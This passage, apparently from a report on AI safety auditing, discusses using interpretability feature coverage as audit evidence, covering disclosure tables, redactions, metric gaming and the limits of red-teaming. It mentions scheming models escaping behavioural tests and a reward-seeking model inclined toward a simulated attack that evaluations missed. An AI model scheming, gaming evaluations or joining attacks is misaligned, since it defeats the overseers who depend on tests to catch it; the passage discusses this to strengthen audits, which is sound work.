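| Auditor identity | Who did the work, who paid for it and any ties to the developer |
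| Evaluation scope | The exact claim, the checkpoint, and whether filters were on |
| Methodology | The dictionary, layer and threshold; the reconstruction error and number of dead features; the number and source of the prompts; the definition of a harmful reply |
| Resource access | Which internals the tester could read or change, how long the tester had, and which requests the developer refused |
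| Process integrity | What the developer could see, choose or redact, and how the tester confirmed which model it was testing |
| Review mechanisms | Who checked the results and what another team would need to repeat them |

The results should include counts as well as percentages, the number of harmful replies from each set of prompts, and the relevant features that no prompt activated. The report should also explain how these results bear on the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. In the worked audit, the replay supports the claim of 60% coverage, but the six harmful replies refute the claim that no serious kind of harm is missing.

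A list of features that the tests did not cover could show attackers where the developer has not looked, and publishing the secret prompts would let developers train on them. The tester could give the developer time to fix the failures before publishing the list. It could also publish a hash of the prompts before the test, so that a trusted reviewer could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

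AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, accepts time-limited redactions to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, access and the terms of the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should say whether a redaction is material to their conclusions. This would be essential for a coverage report, because redacting the dictionary's size or the threshold could make the headline figure meaningless.

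### Objections to coverage as audit evidence

A developer that expects to be judged by its coverage could easily raise the figure by adding encyclopedia articles to its red-team prompts. These could activate thousands of features for botany, chess and railways without testing any safeguards. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gasser et al. (2026) describe in *AI's Measurement Trap* as optimising for a metric instead of the objective it is supposed to track. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

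Testers can make this harder by counting only relevant features, using secret prompts and always reporting failures next to coverage, but they cannot prevent it entirely while the developer supplies the dictionary. The best protection is not to set a pass mark. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for certifying a model, because an uncovered feature is a specific reason to test further, while a high total is only weak reassurance.

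Many uncovered features will be harmless, like a feature for Portuguese verb endings, and others may be impossible to activate with any realistic prompt. Testers can rule out many of these by removing dead features and reading labels. For the rest, a tester who can change activations could amplify a feature and see whether the reply becomes harmful. If it does, the tester should look for a prompt that has the same effect. If the search finds none, the report should list the feature as unresolved, since a more skilled attacker might still find a way to activate it.

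Covered features are not necessarily safe either. One clumsy request about burglary can mark the theft feature as covered, even if a better one would get a harmful reply. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that even a very thorough search that finds no bad behaviour cannot provide very strong evidence that a model is not scheming, because that conclusion rests on many assumptions about how a scheming model would behave. This objection seems correct, and even 100% coverage would not answer it. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking version of Opus that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

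Finally, testers may not have enough people who can interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Work on internals needs rarer skills than most of these assessments do. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

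A coverage audit could be much smaller. At ten seconds per label, one person would need more than ten working weeks to read all 150,000 uncovered features in the example, but under three hours to read a random sample of 1,000. AI models can sort the rest, though people would still need to check a sample of the models' judgements, preferably with some irrelevant labels added deliberately.
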